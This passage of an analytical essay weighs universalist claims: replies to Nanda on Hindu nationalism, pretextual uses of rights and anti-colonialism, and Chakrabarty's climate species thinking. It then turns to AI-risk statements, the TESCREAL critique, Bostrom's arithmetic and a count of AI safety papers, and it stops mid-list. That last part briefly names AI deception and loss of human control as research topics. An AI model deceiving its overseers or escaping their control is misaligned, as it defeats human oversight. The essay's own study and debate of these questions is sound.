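Many of the replies appeared in a 2025 series on the Indian website Kafila. In *Sleeping With the Enemy?*, a response to a video summary of the book, Shamayita Sen (2025) objects that the scholars Nanda accuses are among the most consistent critics of the Hindu right. Subaltern Studies historians described peasants who drew on religion to resist the state, whereas the BJP uses the state to promote one version of a religion. The record of the psychologist Ashis Nandy, one of Nanda's main targets, supports Sen's objection. He attacked secularism in the 1980s, but his theory evidently did not stop him from criticising Hindu nationalists. In 2002 he wrote that an interview with Modi had convinced him he was facing "a classic, clinical case of a fascist".

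Hegde (2025), in *A Shadowed Present and the Onus of Thought*, finds the comparison with Weimar methodologically weak because Nanda lists similarities without considering the differences. One large difference is that the Weimar Republic lasted fourteen years, whereas India, apart from the Emergency of 1975–77, had been a democracy for more than six decades when Modi took office. Even a sympathetic review in Logos, *Meera Nanda’s Postcolonial Theory and the Making of Hindu Nationalism*, describes the link as more of an "elective affinity" than a direct association. The phrase means that two movements find each other's ideas congenial, which can happen without either strengthening the other.

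The timing also makes a large effect unlikely. The BJP rose from two seats in parliament in 1984 to 120 in 1991, nine years before Chakrabarty published *Provincializing Europe*. To show that the theory disabled the opposition, Nanda would need evidence that secular parties or voters abandoned arguments they would otherwise have used successfully. She also calls postcolonial theory "merely a footnote" to older Hindu revivalism, which makes it hard to blame the theory for much. Her case is stronger on education, where officials have presented lessons in ancient "Indian knowledge systems" as mental decolonisation.

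Nivedita Menon (2025), in *The hopeless quest for a pure incorruptible knowledge*, argues that people can use any body of ideas in ways its supporters reject. Israel's government cites gay rights to improve its image, and Stalin called himself a Marxist, but few people conclude that gay rights or Marxism must be false. Menon, who places herself in the decolonial school, says the Hindu right is recolonising India by imposing upper-caste culture on everyone else. For example, the government replaced the colonial penal code with one that has a Sanskritised Hindi name and gives the state even more power to suppress dissent. Menon also complains that India's constitution and laws no longer reliably protect adults who marry across caste or religion, which is a complaint about individual rights that would make sense in any country.

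Menon concedes that Walter Mignolo endorsed a book by J. Sai Deepak, a lawyer who uses decolonial theory to argue for a Hindu state. Mignolo withdrew the endorsement after South Asian scholars objected. Menon thinks Mignolo's mistake was to treat countries such as India and China as if everyone in them thought alike. Paulin Hountondji had earlier found the same mistake in ethnophilosophy, and had seen Mobutu's supporters exploit it.

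The episode suggests a narrower version of Nanda's charge. If scholars object to secularism because it came from Europe, Hindu nationalists can use their argument unchanged, but an objection to states that force one culture on everybody would also condemn the nationalists themselves.

### Rights and anti-colonialism as pretexts

In 2022 Vladimir Putin used both human rights and anti-colonialism to justify Russia's war in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February, he said he was protecting people from genocide by the government in Kyiv. The International Court of Justice said in March that it had seen no evidence to support this claim. In September, as he announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, Putin recalled the slave trade and the plunder of India, and accused the West of trying to preserve a neo-colonial system. Western countries did commit those wrongs, but they did not give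 Russia a right to Ukrainian territory.

Chinese officials have been less blunt. In 2021 China sponsored a resolution at the UN Human Rights Council on the legacies of colonialism. In March 2023 President Xi Jinping, much like the Asian governments in Bangkok, called democracy and freedom common aspirations of all peoples and then said countries should not impose their values on others. Between the resolution and Xi's remarks, the UN human rights office reported that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. China lobbied against a debate on the report, and the Council rejected the debate by 19 votes to 17, with 11 abstentions.

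Western governments have misused the language of rights in similar ways. King Leopold II of Belgium won international support for his rule over the Congo partly by promising to fight the slave trade, and then built a system of forced labour there. Nivedita Menon recalls that when the United States bombed Iraq, it contrasted its own women soldiers with veiled Iraqi women. Human Rights Watch argued in 2004 that the 2003 invasion of Iraq was not a humanitarian intervention, because Saddam Hussein was not carrying out mass killings at the time. His forces had killed tens of thousands of Kurds in 1988, but the United States was then supporting him against Iran. In 2011, the UN Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya, and NATO's campaign helped rebels overthrow the government. A British parliamentary committee later concluded that the effort to protect civilians had become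 one of regime change.

Defenders of universalism apply a double standard if they call the Iraq war an abuse of human rights language but treat Hindu nationalism as the natural result of decolonial theory. Decolonial critics do the same if they condemn human rights because of the war but dismiss Sai Deepak's book as a distortion of decolonial theory. Putin's speeches do not discredit the right not to be murdered or the case against empire. His appeals to both ideas show that they have some authority, since he expected them to persuade people.

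The misuse of a principle is better evidence about who should apply it than about whether it is sound. Leopold decided for himself whether he was ending slavery, and China's government claims to decide which values its citizens hold. One useful check is whether a government lets people under its power make the same claim against it. Indonesia would have failed this check over East Timor, and so would the United States, which in 2003 accepted no outside judgement on its conduct in Iraq. Another check is whether the people a government says it is protecting can safely disagree with it. Amartya Sen accepts that foreigners may concern themselves with anyone's rights, but he does not conclude that they have a general right to intervene, and the record of humanitarian wars supports his caution.

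## Climate change and the argument over humanity as a species

Leopold and Putin said they were protecting particular peoples, whereas climate scientists say that human beings as a whole have changed the planet's climate and put themselves in danger. Dipesh Chakrabarty was suspicious of European universals and had argued in his work on India that abstract categories such as capital miss local ways of life. He asked what the phrase "human beings" conceals, since some people have burned far more coal and oil than others, but he decided that he needed the idea of humanity anyway.

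In a 2009 essay in the journal *Critical Inquiry*, available on Eurozine as *The climate of history*, Chakrabarty argued that climate change requires species thinking, which means treating humanity as one biological species that acts or suffers as a whole. He admitted that twenty-five years of reading Marxists, Subaltern Studies, postcolonial critics and theorists of globalisation "had not really prepared me" to make sense of climate change. He adopted the term "Anthropocene", which the chemist Paul Crutzen and the biologist Eugene Stoermer had proposed in 2000 for an epoch in which human activity is a main influence on the planet's environment. They thought this epoch had replaced the Holocene, the warm period of roughly the past 11,700 years in which people took up farming.

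### Chakrabarty's four theses

1. Human-caused climate change breaks down the old distinction between natural history and human history.
2. The Anthropocene complicates histories that describe the modern age as a growth in freedom.
3. Historians need to combine the history of capitalism with the history of the human species.
4. Combining them tests the limits of what historians can understand.

Chakrabarty's first thesis challenges historians' habit of leaving nature to scientists. The Oxford philosopher R. G. Collingwood held that historians study the thought behind people's actions, and that natural events have no thought behind them. Stalin gave a cruder reason in 1938, when he wrote that Europe had gone through three social systems in three thousand years while its geography hardly changed. Chakrabarty replies that people have now become a geological force. They have always been biological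 agents, both individually and collectively, but they could change the planet's climate only collectively, once they had the numbers and the technology. He exaggerates how firmly earlier writers separated people from nature. Diderot explained herding and farming by the soil, and the naturalist Buffon argued in 1778 that people could warm a region by clearing its forests. Buffon was thinking of deliberate improvement, however, while Chakrabarty describes an unintended effect.

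The second thesis bears most directly on the Enlightenment. Chakrabarty writes that since about 1750 people have sought freedom through rights, the abolition of slavery and decolonisation, while switching from wood to coal, oil and gas. He thinks most modern freedoms have needed a lot of energy. That is true of the freedom to travel, but much less true of the rights that anticolonial movements demanded. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue won their freedom without burning coal, and a government does not need oil to stop torturing prisoners. Chakrabarty does not conclude that the pursuit of freedom was a mistake. He writes that the Anthropocene makes the Enlightenment, by which he means reason, even more necessary, although he doubts that politics will ever follow reason alone.

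Chakrabarty expected the left to object to the third thesis. If industrial capitalism caused the warming, a history of capitalism should be enough to explain it. He accepts that nothing in human nature forced people to burn coal, and that historical accidents had much to do with it. But he argues that such a history explains only how the warming came about:

1. Farming, cities and everything that people have built on them developed in a stable climate, which let grasses such as wheat and barley grow.
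2. People did not create these conditions, and they need them under capitalism, socialism or any other system.
3. Warming is dangerous because it disturbs conditions that people need as living things.
4. A history of capitalism therefore cannot explain, by itself, why warming is dangerous.

This is a good argument, but it supports only half of species thinking. It shows that humans share a vulnerability but gives no reason to think they share responsibility for the warming.

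"Species" is also an awkward word for a postcolonial historian. Sylvia Wynter traces modern racism to a biological definition of the human, and Chakrabarty acknowledges that people have put biology to dangerous political uses. He replies, citing the historian Daniel Lord Smail, that species in Darwin's theory have no fixed essence and no normal type. Biology therefore provides no standard of a true human being by which to rank people. This refutes the racist argument from biology, but it would not have stopped racists from making it.

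### A universal without a shared identity

Chakrabarty's fourth thesis starts from the way historians use experience. A reader of a book about English weavers can imagine working a loom for low pay, but nobody can imagine being a species in the same way, because people experience a flood or a drought and not being *Homo sapiens*. They can only infer from scientific evidence that they belong to a species that has changed the climate.

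Chakrabarty therefore looks for a universal that doesn't depend on people recognising themselves in it. Hegel's philosophy of history makes each people's story a stage in one larger story, and Aníbal Quijano objected to European accounts of progress for doing the same. Chakrabarty instead proposes a universal that "arises from a shared sense of a catastrophe" and would support a global approach to politics "without the myth of a global identity". He provisionally calls this "negative universal history", a phrase from an unpublished paper by Antonio Vázquez-Arroyo, who developed it from the work of Theodor Adorno and Walter Benjamin.

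A rice farmer in Bangladesh and a hotel owner in Florida can both have reason to fear the same rising sea without sharing a religion, a language or an idea of the good life. In this respect the proposal avoids the charge of imposition, because nobody has to become more European to take part. The drafters of the Universal Declaration similarly agreed on rights without agreeing on where those rights came from.

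The weak point is the word "sense", because people can be in the same danger without feeling it equally. Chakrabarty himself later observed, in *The Human Condition in the Anthropocene* (2015), that people discuss global warming less in countries such as India, where corruption and pollution are the main worries, than in Europe and North America. A universal that consists of a shared feeling therefore did not yet exist, while one that consists of the danger itself depends on how widely people share that danger, which became the subject of the longest argument about the essay.

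### Who caused the warming

The best-known objection to species thinking comes from Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg, human ecologists at Lund University in Sweden. In *The geology of mankind?* (2014), they attack the story that humanity rose to power over the earth by learning to control fire and eventually came to burn fossil fuels. They argue that something all human groups have in common cannot explain what only some of them did. People everywhere had used fire for a very long time before a small number of British factory owners invested in steam engines, and the rest of humanity had no say in that decision.

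Malm and Hornborg support this with figures on emissions. In the early twenty-first century the poorest 45 per cent of people produced 7 per cent of emissions, and the richest 7 per cent produced half. As of 2008, the advanced capitalist countries had 18.8 per cent of the world's population but had emitted 72.7 per cent of the carbon dioxide released since 1850. They also argue that species thinking discourages action, because people can reorganise an economy but cannot change an evolved trait.

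Vivek Chibber, a Marxist, had defended universal concepts against Chakrabarty in the dispute over Subaltern Studies, but in the climate debate Marxists accused Chakrabarty of relying on a false universal, "humanity". Their position is consistent, because they hold that capital works the same way everywhere and that the word "humanity" conceals the role of capitalists. Decolonial critics make the same charge of concealment against human rights.

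More recent estimates support them. In its *Q&A* (2025), the Stockholm Environment Institute attributes 47 per cent of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to the richest tenth of people and 8 per cent to the poorest half. The institute estimated these shares, rather than measuring them, by dividing up each country's total on the assumption that people's emissions rise in proportion to their income, between a minimum and a maximum.

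The World Inequality Lab's *Climate, a Capital Problem* compares two ways of attributing emissions to people. If consumers are responsible for the goods they buy, the richest 1 per cent account for 15 per cent of emissions and the poorest half for 10 per cent. If owners are responsible for what their companies emit, the shares are 41 per cent and 3 per cent. The second method covers only about 60 per cent of emissions, because it leaves out sources such as private cars and home heating. Neither method is the only correct one, since a driver and an oil company's shareholder both contribute to the same exhaust fumes. But the poorest half of humanity has a small share under both.

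The gap between countries looks narrower than it did in 2014. The Center for Global Development attributes between 49 and 51 per cent of greenhouse gas emissions since 1850 to developed countries, which had 17 per cent of the world's people in 2024. This differs from Malm and Hornborg's figure partly because it counts gases other than carbon dioxide and partly because emissions have grown in other countries. Carbon Brief's *World's biggest historic polluter* puts the United States first, with 542 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1850, followed by China with 336 billion and Russia with 185 billion.

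Malm and Hornborg are therefore right that "humanity" is a poor answer to who caused the warming. Chakrabarty had already conceded much of this in the 2009 essay, where he accepted the historical role of the rich countries and did not oppose asking them to do more. But he also wrote there of "the effects of our actions as a species", and his argument for the third thesis does not support that phrase. Chakrabarty (2016) added in *Whose Anthropocene?* that rich and poor people both put pressure on other forms of life, in different ways and for different reasons. That may be true of fishing or clearing land, but it does little to show that the poorest half of humanity is a cause of climate change.

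### The name and the geologists' vote

Some critics wanted to replace "Anthropocene" with "Capitalocene". In his 2015 lectures Chakrabarty defended the older name by distinguishing two words for the human being. Scientists use *anthropos* only to distinguish this warming from earlier ones caused by volcanoes or asteroids, not to assign blame. He used the Latin *homo* for humanity as a political subject, which has conflicting interests and argues about justice. He added that the names of geological periods do not usually mention causes, and gave the example of "Holocene", which means "recent".

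A forest ranger who reports that human beings, not lightning, started a fire is right even if a single camper dropped the match, but the report does not help find the camper. Malm and Hornborg object to "humanity" as a causal explanation as well as an accusation, so Chakrabarty cannot answer them by saying that he means it causally.

The Australian philosopher Clive Hamilton, who has long written on the Anthropocene, is less patient with the critics. In *Thinking the Anthropocene #2 Tragedy and politics* (2026), he says "Industrialocene" would be more accurate than "Capitalocene", because the Soviet Union emitted more per unit of GDP than the United States. That comparison shows that the Soviet economy was dirtier for its size, but not that it did more damage. Hamilton also asks when social scientists acquired the right to name divisions of geological time.

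In March 2024 a subcommission of the International Union of Geological Sciences, which has the authority to define epochs, rejected a proposal to make the Anthropocene one by 12 votes to 4, with 2 abstentions. The union upheld the result despite complaints about the procedure. A working group had proposed that the epoch begin in 1952, with its reference point in the mud of Crawford Lake in Ontario, where plutonium from hydrogen bomb tests marks the layer. Opponents thought that some seventy years was too short for an epoch and that a 1952 boundary left out thousands of years of farming and forest clearance. Some preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, which needs no single starting date. They did not deny that people were changing the climate. The union expected scientists and the public to keep using the word informally.

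The vote does not affect Chakrabarty's argument about vulnerability, since wheat needs the same temperatures whatever geologists call the present. But it weakens his defence of the name as a neutral technical label. "Anthropocene" is now mainly a word that people use in public argument, so its critics may reasonably ask whom it seems to blame. Rob Nixon, in *The Anthropocene*, asks what a record in the rocks would reveal about human communities' unequal power to change the earth. The plutonium in Crawford Lake would reveal little about this inequality, even though only a handful of governments had tested the bombs.

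Hamilton still treats the epoch as a fact, and neither of his 2026 essays mentions the vote. In the earlier one, *Thinking the Anthropocene #1 Towards a new anthropocentrism* (2026), he relies on Earth System science, which studies the planet as a single system, and identifies the epoch with a change in how that system has worked since the Second World War. He thinks dating the Anthropocene from early farming excuses modern industry, because warming then looks like the result of people doing what they have always done. On this point he agrees with Malm and Hornborg.

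### Lifeboats for the rich

In the most disputed sentence of his 2009 essay, Chakrabarty wrote that privileged people can escape an economic crisis, but that climate change leaves them "no lifeboats". He cited a drought in Australia and fires in wealthy neighbourhoods of California. Malm and Hornborg answered that there will be lifeboats for the rich as long as there are human societies. They pointed to the differences between Black and white neighbourhoods of New Orleans in Hurricane Katrina, between Haiti and Manhattan in Hurricane Sandy, and between Bangladesh and the Netherlands as the sea rises. Jessica Barnes, one of the scholars to whom Chakrabarty replied in 2016, added that a fire does less harm to a family with insurance and a car to escape in.

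Chakrabarty replied that his critics on the left shared an assumption with rich people who expect to buy their way out of trouble. Wealthy investors cannot wait out climate change as they would a recession, because it could pass a tipping point that nobody can predict. A mass extinction would not benefit the rich, and a collapse in population would deprive capitalists of the cheap labour they depend on. He cited the climate scientist James Hansen, who had his own American grandchildren in mind when he titled his book *Storms of My Grandchildren*. Rich and poor "are not affected in the same way, but they are all affected", Chakrabarty wrote, and he agreed that for now climate change harms the poor more.

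Chakrabarty's critics have the better evidence on the damage seen so far. The World Inequality Lab reports that 89 per cent of the people exposed to floods live in low- and middle-income countries, and that the poorest half of the world could bear up to 75 per cent of climate damage by 2050, relative to income and wealth. Richer households "are not immune, but they are better protected", since they can move, buy insurance or diversify their wealth. The Californian fires Chakrabarty cites are examples of this. Even so, insurance covers only about 35 per cent of climate losses in high-income countries, and Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) lists more than 50,000 deaths in Europe last summer among the recent effects of climate change.

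Chakrabarty's remark about lifeboats is much more plausible for an extreme future. A rich person's safety depends on farms, hospitals, police and banks, which all need other people to run them. If harvests failed on several continents at once and governments fell, money would buy much less protection. Under current policies, Climate Action Tracker expects about 2.7°C of warming by 2100. That would do enormous harm, but it is not general collapse. Chakrabarty says only that the danger of a tipping point is real, and does not estimate how likely collapse is. Even a small chance of collapse could give everyone a reason to prevent it.

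People can also all be affected by climate change without having the same interests. An elderly oil investor may lose a beach house to the sea and still profit overall if governments delay action for twenty years. Chakrabarty conceded in 2009 that some people would gain for a time. He responds by invoking their grandchildren, but this works only for people who care about what happens after they die.

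One of his replies shows a limit of species thinking. He imagines that the rich do have lifeboats and are the only survivors of a catastrophe, and remarks that the species would then have survived. That is true, but billions of people would have died. A concern for the species alone cannot explain what would be wrong with that outcome, whereas moral universalism can, because under moral universalism each person matters.

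### Who can still prevent the worst

A further difficulty, Hamilton argues, is that the countries most to blame for the warming may no longer be the ones that can do most to stop it. China became the largest emitter in 2006, and according to Hamilton its annual emissions now exceed those of the United States, Japan and the European Union combined. He concludes that decisions in Beijing will affect the future climate much more than decisions in Washington. Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) attributes to China 32 per cent of the 38.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted from fossil fuels in 2026, and half of the emissions avoided worldwide through renewable energy and electric vehicles. India's emissions are likely to rise by 4.4 per cent.

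Hamilton proposes to speak of humanity when discussing deep time, and of classes, nations and economic systems when discussing politics. He calls his wider view a "new anthropocentrism". In this view, human beings are the only force of nature that can decide to stop, which gives them a responsibility no other creature has. Cyanobacteria also transformed the planet, he notes, but they made no decisions. He criticises philosophers who treat people as just one species among many, because their view leaves nobody to take responsibility. But humanity as a whole has no parliament or treasury through which to make decisions. As Chakrabarty said in his 2015 lectures, it is never a single working agent, and its political unity is always still "to come". The decisions Hamilton has in mind belong to governments, companies and voters, and he admits he has no easy answer to the question of which humans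 are responsible.

His argument about Beijing also relies too much on annual totals, which show where cuts would matter most but not who can best afford them. A country with modest emissions can still pay for solar power abroad, and an investor can sell or close a coal plant in another country. The World Inequality Lab finds that ownership of capital accounts for 75 to 95 per cent of the footprint of the richest people in France, Germany and the United States. These people could therefore cut their emissions a great deal without living any worse, unlike a family that burns fuel to keep warm. Blame and the ability to act still go together more closely among individuals than among countries.

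Since the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, governments have described their duties on climate change as "common but differentiated responsibilities". The responsibilities differ because countries differ in past emissions and present wealth. Chakrabarty thinks it is harder to explain why they are common, and in his 2016 reply he looked for a basis in the enlightened self-interest of the rich. He asked why rich nations, which "were never known for their altruism", would do anything about warming if only the poor suffered.

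This prediction is hard to fault, but it makes the duty to act depend on the absence of lifeboats. The 2022 floods in Pakistan caused about $40 billion in damage and posed no threat to shareholders in Houston or Frankfurt. If self-interest were the only reason to act, those shareholders would have owed Pakistanis nothing. Malm and Hornborg's emissions figures matter morally because people should not profit from harming others, wherever those others live, even if the water never reaches the people who profited.

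## Statements about humanity in AI safety and the decolonial objection

Chakrabarty argued that climate change leaves even the rich without lifeboats, and many people who work on AI safety make a similar argument about artificial intelligence. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or loss of human control. Those who warn that AI poses an existential risk, one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, usually rely on the shared-stake claim that all human beings have a common interest in avoiding an AI catastrophe. Critics reply that a small and mostly Western group is once more deciding what counts as a danger to humanity.

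### Public statements from 2023 to 2026

The shortest of these warnings is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The first fifty signatories on the list include people working in China, Russia and Taiwan, but nobody with a listed post in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. In its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre also called it crucial to address the harm AI already does, and cited a poll of Americans to show public concern.

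Governments made a more modest claim that November, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union warned that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction, and they discussed bias, human rights and the gap between rich and poor countries at some length. The participants included Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Of all these documents, the declaration has the widest support outside the West and makes the weakest claim about the danger. Only three African countries took part, whereas four belonged to the UN in 1948.

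The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms all humans at nearly every mental task, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and there is "strong public buy-in". An introductory note lists dangers ranging from economic obsolescence and loss of liberty to "potential human extinction". One count showed 71,390 signatures, and the institute has elsewhere given a total of 134,015. Its politically diverse signatories include the right-wing strategist Steve Bannon and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

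In the institute's account of the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, Hardin (2026) quotes its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, who complained that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their plans were acceptable and added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable." The institute had polled only Americans, 64 per cent of whom wanted no superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable.

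More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), whose first principle includes the words "Humanity must remain in control." The declaration also rejects an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. Its website cites a poll of 1,004 likely American voters in its support. The Future of Life Institute quotes a supporter who presents the declaration as the guide for a movement of "ordinary Americans".

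In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and Fortune (2026) soon reported more than 1,200 signatures. The signatories, who include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, fear that automated AI research could outrun "our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing it down. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition for a global slowdown, is open to people in more than a hundred countries, including Haiti. The Center for AI Safety planned to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

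Addressing Washington makes practical sense because the US government can regulate the American companies that lead the field, but there is no practical reason to treat a survey of Americans as a survey of humanity. Aguirre's remark is a small but clear example of what Sylvia Wynter means by Man.

### Gebru and Torres on the movement's roots

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and later founded the research institute DAIR. Émile Torres, a philosopher, once belonged to the movement that the two of them now criticise. They make the same charges of origin and concealment that decolonial writers make against human rights, though they do not draw mainly on Latin American decolonial thought.

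Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper "The TESCREAL Bundle" takes its name from seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, Effective Altruism and longtermism. Torres considers transhumanism and longtermism the most important. Transhumanists want to use technology to radically enhance human beings. Longtermists give great moral weight to the very large number of people who may live in the distant future. In Truthdig's public conversation *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru and Torres explain the history roughly as follows.

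1. Eugenicists of the early twentieth century tried to improve the human stock by influencing who had children.
2. Some of them hoped to go further and produce a superior species, and this hope became transhumanism.
3. From the 1970s and 1980s, genetic engineering, the prospect of nanotechnology and eventually AI offered transhumanists new means to that end.
4. People from these circles developed the idea of existential risk, and their money and ideas helped to create the companies now racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

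Gebru and Torres conclude that racism, contempt for disabled people and other eugenic attitudes remain widespread in the movement. According to the summary of their paper in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the movement harms marginalised groups while using talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability.

The second step is easy to document. Julian Huxley, who ran UNESCO when it surveyed thinkers about human rights, was a eugenicist and popularized the word "transhumanism" in 1957. But his example also shows that an idea's origins prove little about its merit, since few people would reject UNESCO's literacy work because of Huxley's opinions.

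The conclusion needs evidence about people alive now. Torres offers some, noting that leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and intelligence. This is good evidence about those longtermists but poor evidence about the evangelical leaders and trade unionists who have supported recent statements. The signatories of the March 2026 declaration explicitly rejected the transhumanist hope of replacing humanity. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative at all.

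Torres also argues that AI's enthusiasts and those who fear extinction want the same future and disagree mainly about whether AI will kill everyone first. According to Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, some who had hoped for a "post-human" civilisation among the stars began to worry, as the technology came closer, that it would destroy both humanity and this utopia. If so, talk of humanity's survival sometimes conceals a defence of a particular vision of its future. This claim is easiest to check in the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who did most to define existential risk.

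### How Bostrom ranks catastrophes

In a 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are global and terminal. He wrote that for humankind as a whole, even the worst disasters so far were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". His examples included the two world wars and smallpox, which killed a large part of the population of the Americas after 1492.

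In *Calamity Theory* (2021), Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object that this typology ranks a genocide below an existential risk. If humanity is the unit, the destruction of one people is a loss from which the whole can recover, even though that people does not. On this scale, even the conquest of America, which decolonial writers regard as the beginning of modernity, counts as a local event.

Bostrom's categories alone do not tell anyone to neglect a genocide. A doctor can rank an epidemic above a single death and still treat the patient. The ranking becomes more troubling when it is combined with the arithmetic in his 2013 paper "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority":

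1. Suppose a billion people live on Earth at any time for another billion years, and each lives for a century. That makes 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ future lives.
2. Suppose someone reduces the chance of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸.
3. The expected gain is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, which is a hundred times a million.

Anyone who accepts this calculation should, if forced to choose, prefer that tiny reduction to the certain rescue of a people of five million. Gebru recalls hearing a version of the argument more than ten years before she and Torres wrote their paper and finding it ridiculous. The argument assumes that the loss of people who may never exist counts the same as the deaths of people alive now, and many philosophers reject that assumption. None of the public statements relies on this argument, so Schuster and Woods's objection applies more directly to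 Bostrom than to everyone who fears an AI catastrophe.

Bostrom also counts some futures as existential catastrophes even if nobody dies, such as one in which humanity never reaches "technological maturity". In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, Singh and Vale see technological maturity as an ideal of endless accumulation that extends to colonising other planets. They also criticise Bostrom using his own category of "flawed realization", in which humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". They propose that this category should include a world that avoids a hostile superintelligence, or even builds a friendly one, but causes ecological collapse and misery in poor countries in the process. This is a fair reading of Bostrom's words if the damage is permanent.

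Singh and Vale also claim that AI already poses risks to the Global South "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that the existential risk literature predicts. They point to autonomous weapons that armies from richer countries deploy in the Middle East and Africa, chatbots replacing call-centre workers in the Philippines, and the mining AI requires and the electronic waste it produces. These examples show serious harm but not equal magnitude, since none threatens to kill everyone in a country. Singh and Vale are more convincing about vulnerability. A government with little money for unemployment benefits or pollution control has less protection against the same shock, just as the critics of species thinking argued about floods.

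### Silva and Oduro's count of research papers

In *Whose Safety?* (November 2026), Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro use Wynter's account of Man to test the objection against what AI researchers publish. They argue that the field's definition of safety determines "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. Asked in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". They also note that the safety policies of leading AI companies mostly require action on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and rarely on racial discrimination. The exceptions they found are NVIDIA and Cohere.

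Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences, seven on machine learning and language technology and three on AI ethics. They used a language model to classify each paper as safety, ethics, reliability or none of these. They then used a second model to analyse the likely safety and ethics papers more closely, recording what harms the papers mentioned, what evidence they used and whether they discussed race. They made three predictions and specified what result would have counted against each.

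All three predictions held. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of accepted papers, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent, overtaking ethics papers, which made up 6.0 per cent. Research on race did not spread into the main conferences as safety research did. The three ethics conferences published only 2.5 per cent of all the papers, but more than half of the 254 that focused on race. Safety and ethics papers also differed in the evidence they used and the people they mentioned.

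| Share of papers | Safety (2,182) | Ethics (4,226) |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draw on systems in actual use | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Name Black or African-diaspora communities | 0% | 1.8% |

Only eight safety papers mention race, six of them just as a label in a dataset. No safety paper names Black communities, as the last row shows. At the rate found in ethics papers, about forty would have, so the zero is not due to a small sample.

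However, Silva and Oduro told the models to classify social bias in language models as ethics, unless a paper treated it mainly as a safety problem of advanced systems. They acknowledge that this makes the separation of race from safety "partly true by construction", and offer three measures that they consider independent of the classification. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, is not really independent, because the rule has already moved most papers on racial bias out of the safety category. The place of publication and the vocabulary of the papers about race are better checks. Only 3 of the 254 papers about race describe racial harm in safety terms. The rest include papers showing that filters for toxic language, and training meant to align models with human values, can disadvantage speakers of African American English. These papers describe harm caused by safety measures,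 but still treat it as a question of ethics.

The 11 per cent figure measures how often safety researchers discuss the kinds of social harm that ethics researchers study, not how often they have human victims in mind. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk does not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper about the risk that AI could kill everyone would fall among the other 89 per cent.

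Silva and Oduro also found that only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, belonged to the categories they count as research on catastrophic risk, such as deception by AI systems and help with biological weapons. This is awkward for a field that justifies its work by the danger of catastrophe. But they sorted papers by topic, which doesn't show why the research was done. A researcher may study the inner workings of models, the largest topic with 761 papers, because she fears losing control of AI systems. They also left out workshops, preprints and company reports, although they describe AI safety as a community that developed mainly outside universities.

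Reading only titles and abstracts can also miss papers that discuss race in the body. The classifications seem reasonably accurate. When a different model repeated part of the work, its labels matched the originals well on race and social harm, but less well on whether a paper was really concerned with safety or ethics. One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96 of them. In all four mistakes that she or her colleague found about naming Black communities, the study had missed a paper that named them, so the true number of ethics papers that do so is probably somewhat higher than the 77 it counted.

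The study is good evidence about whose harms AI safety researchers name when they present their work. Silva and Oduro go further and conclude that the "us" whom the field wants to save is Wynter's Man. They recorded which communities were named only when a paper focused on race, so they cannot say whether safety papers mention Europeans, or anyone else, more often. The numbers would be much the same if safety researchers wrote almost entirely about models. The abstracts also contain no evidence about whether an AI catastrophe would spare anyone. Papers on asteroid orbits rarely name Black communities either, but whom an asteroid would kill depends on its size and path.

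## Whether the claim of a shared human stake in AI survives

The shared-stake claim can mean at least four things:

- Exposure: a catastrophe would harm everyone.
- Responsibility: everyone helps to cause the danger or has a duty to prevent it.
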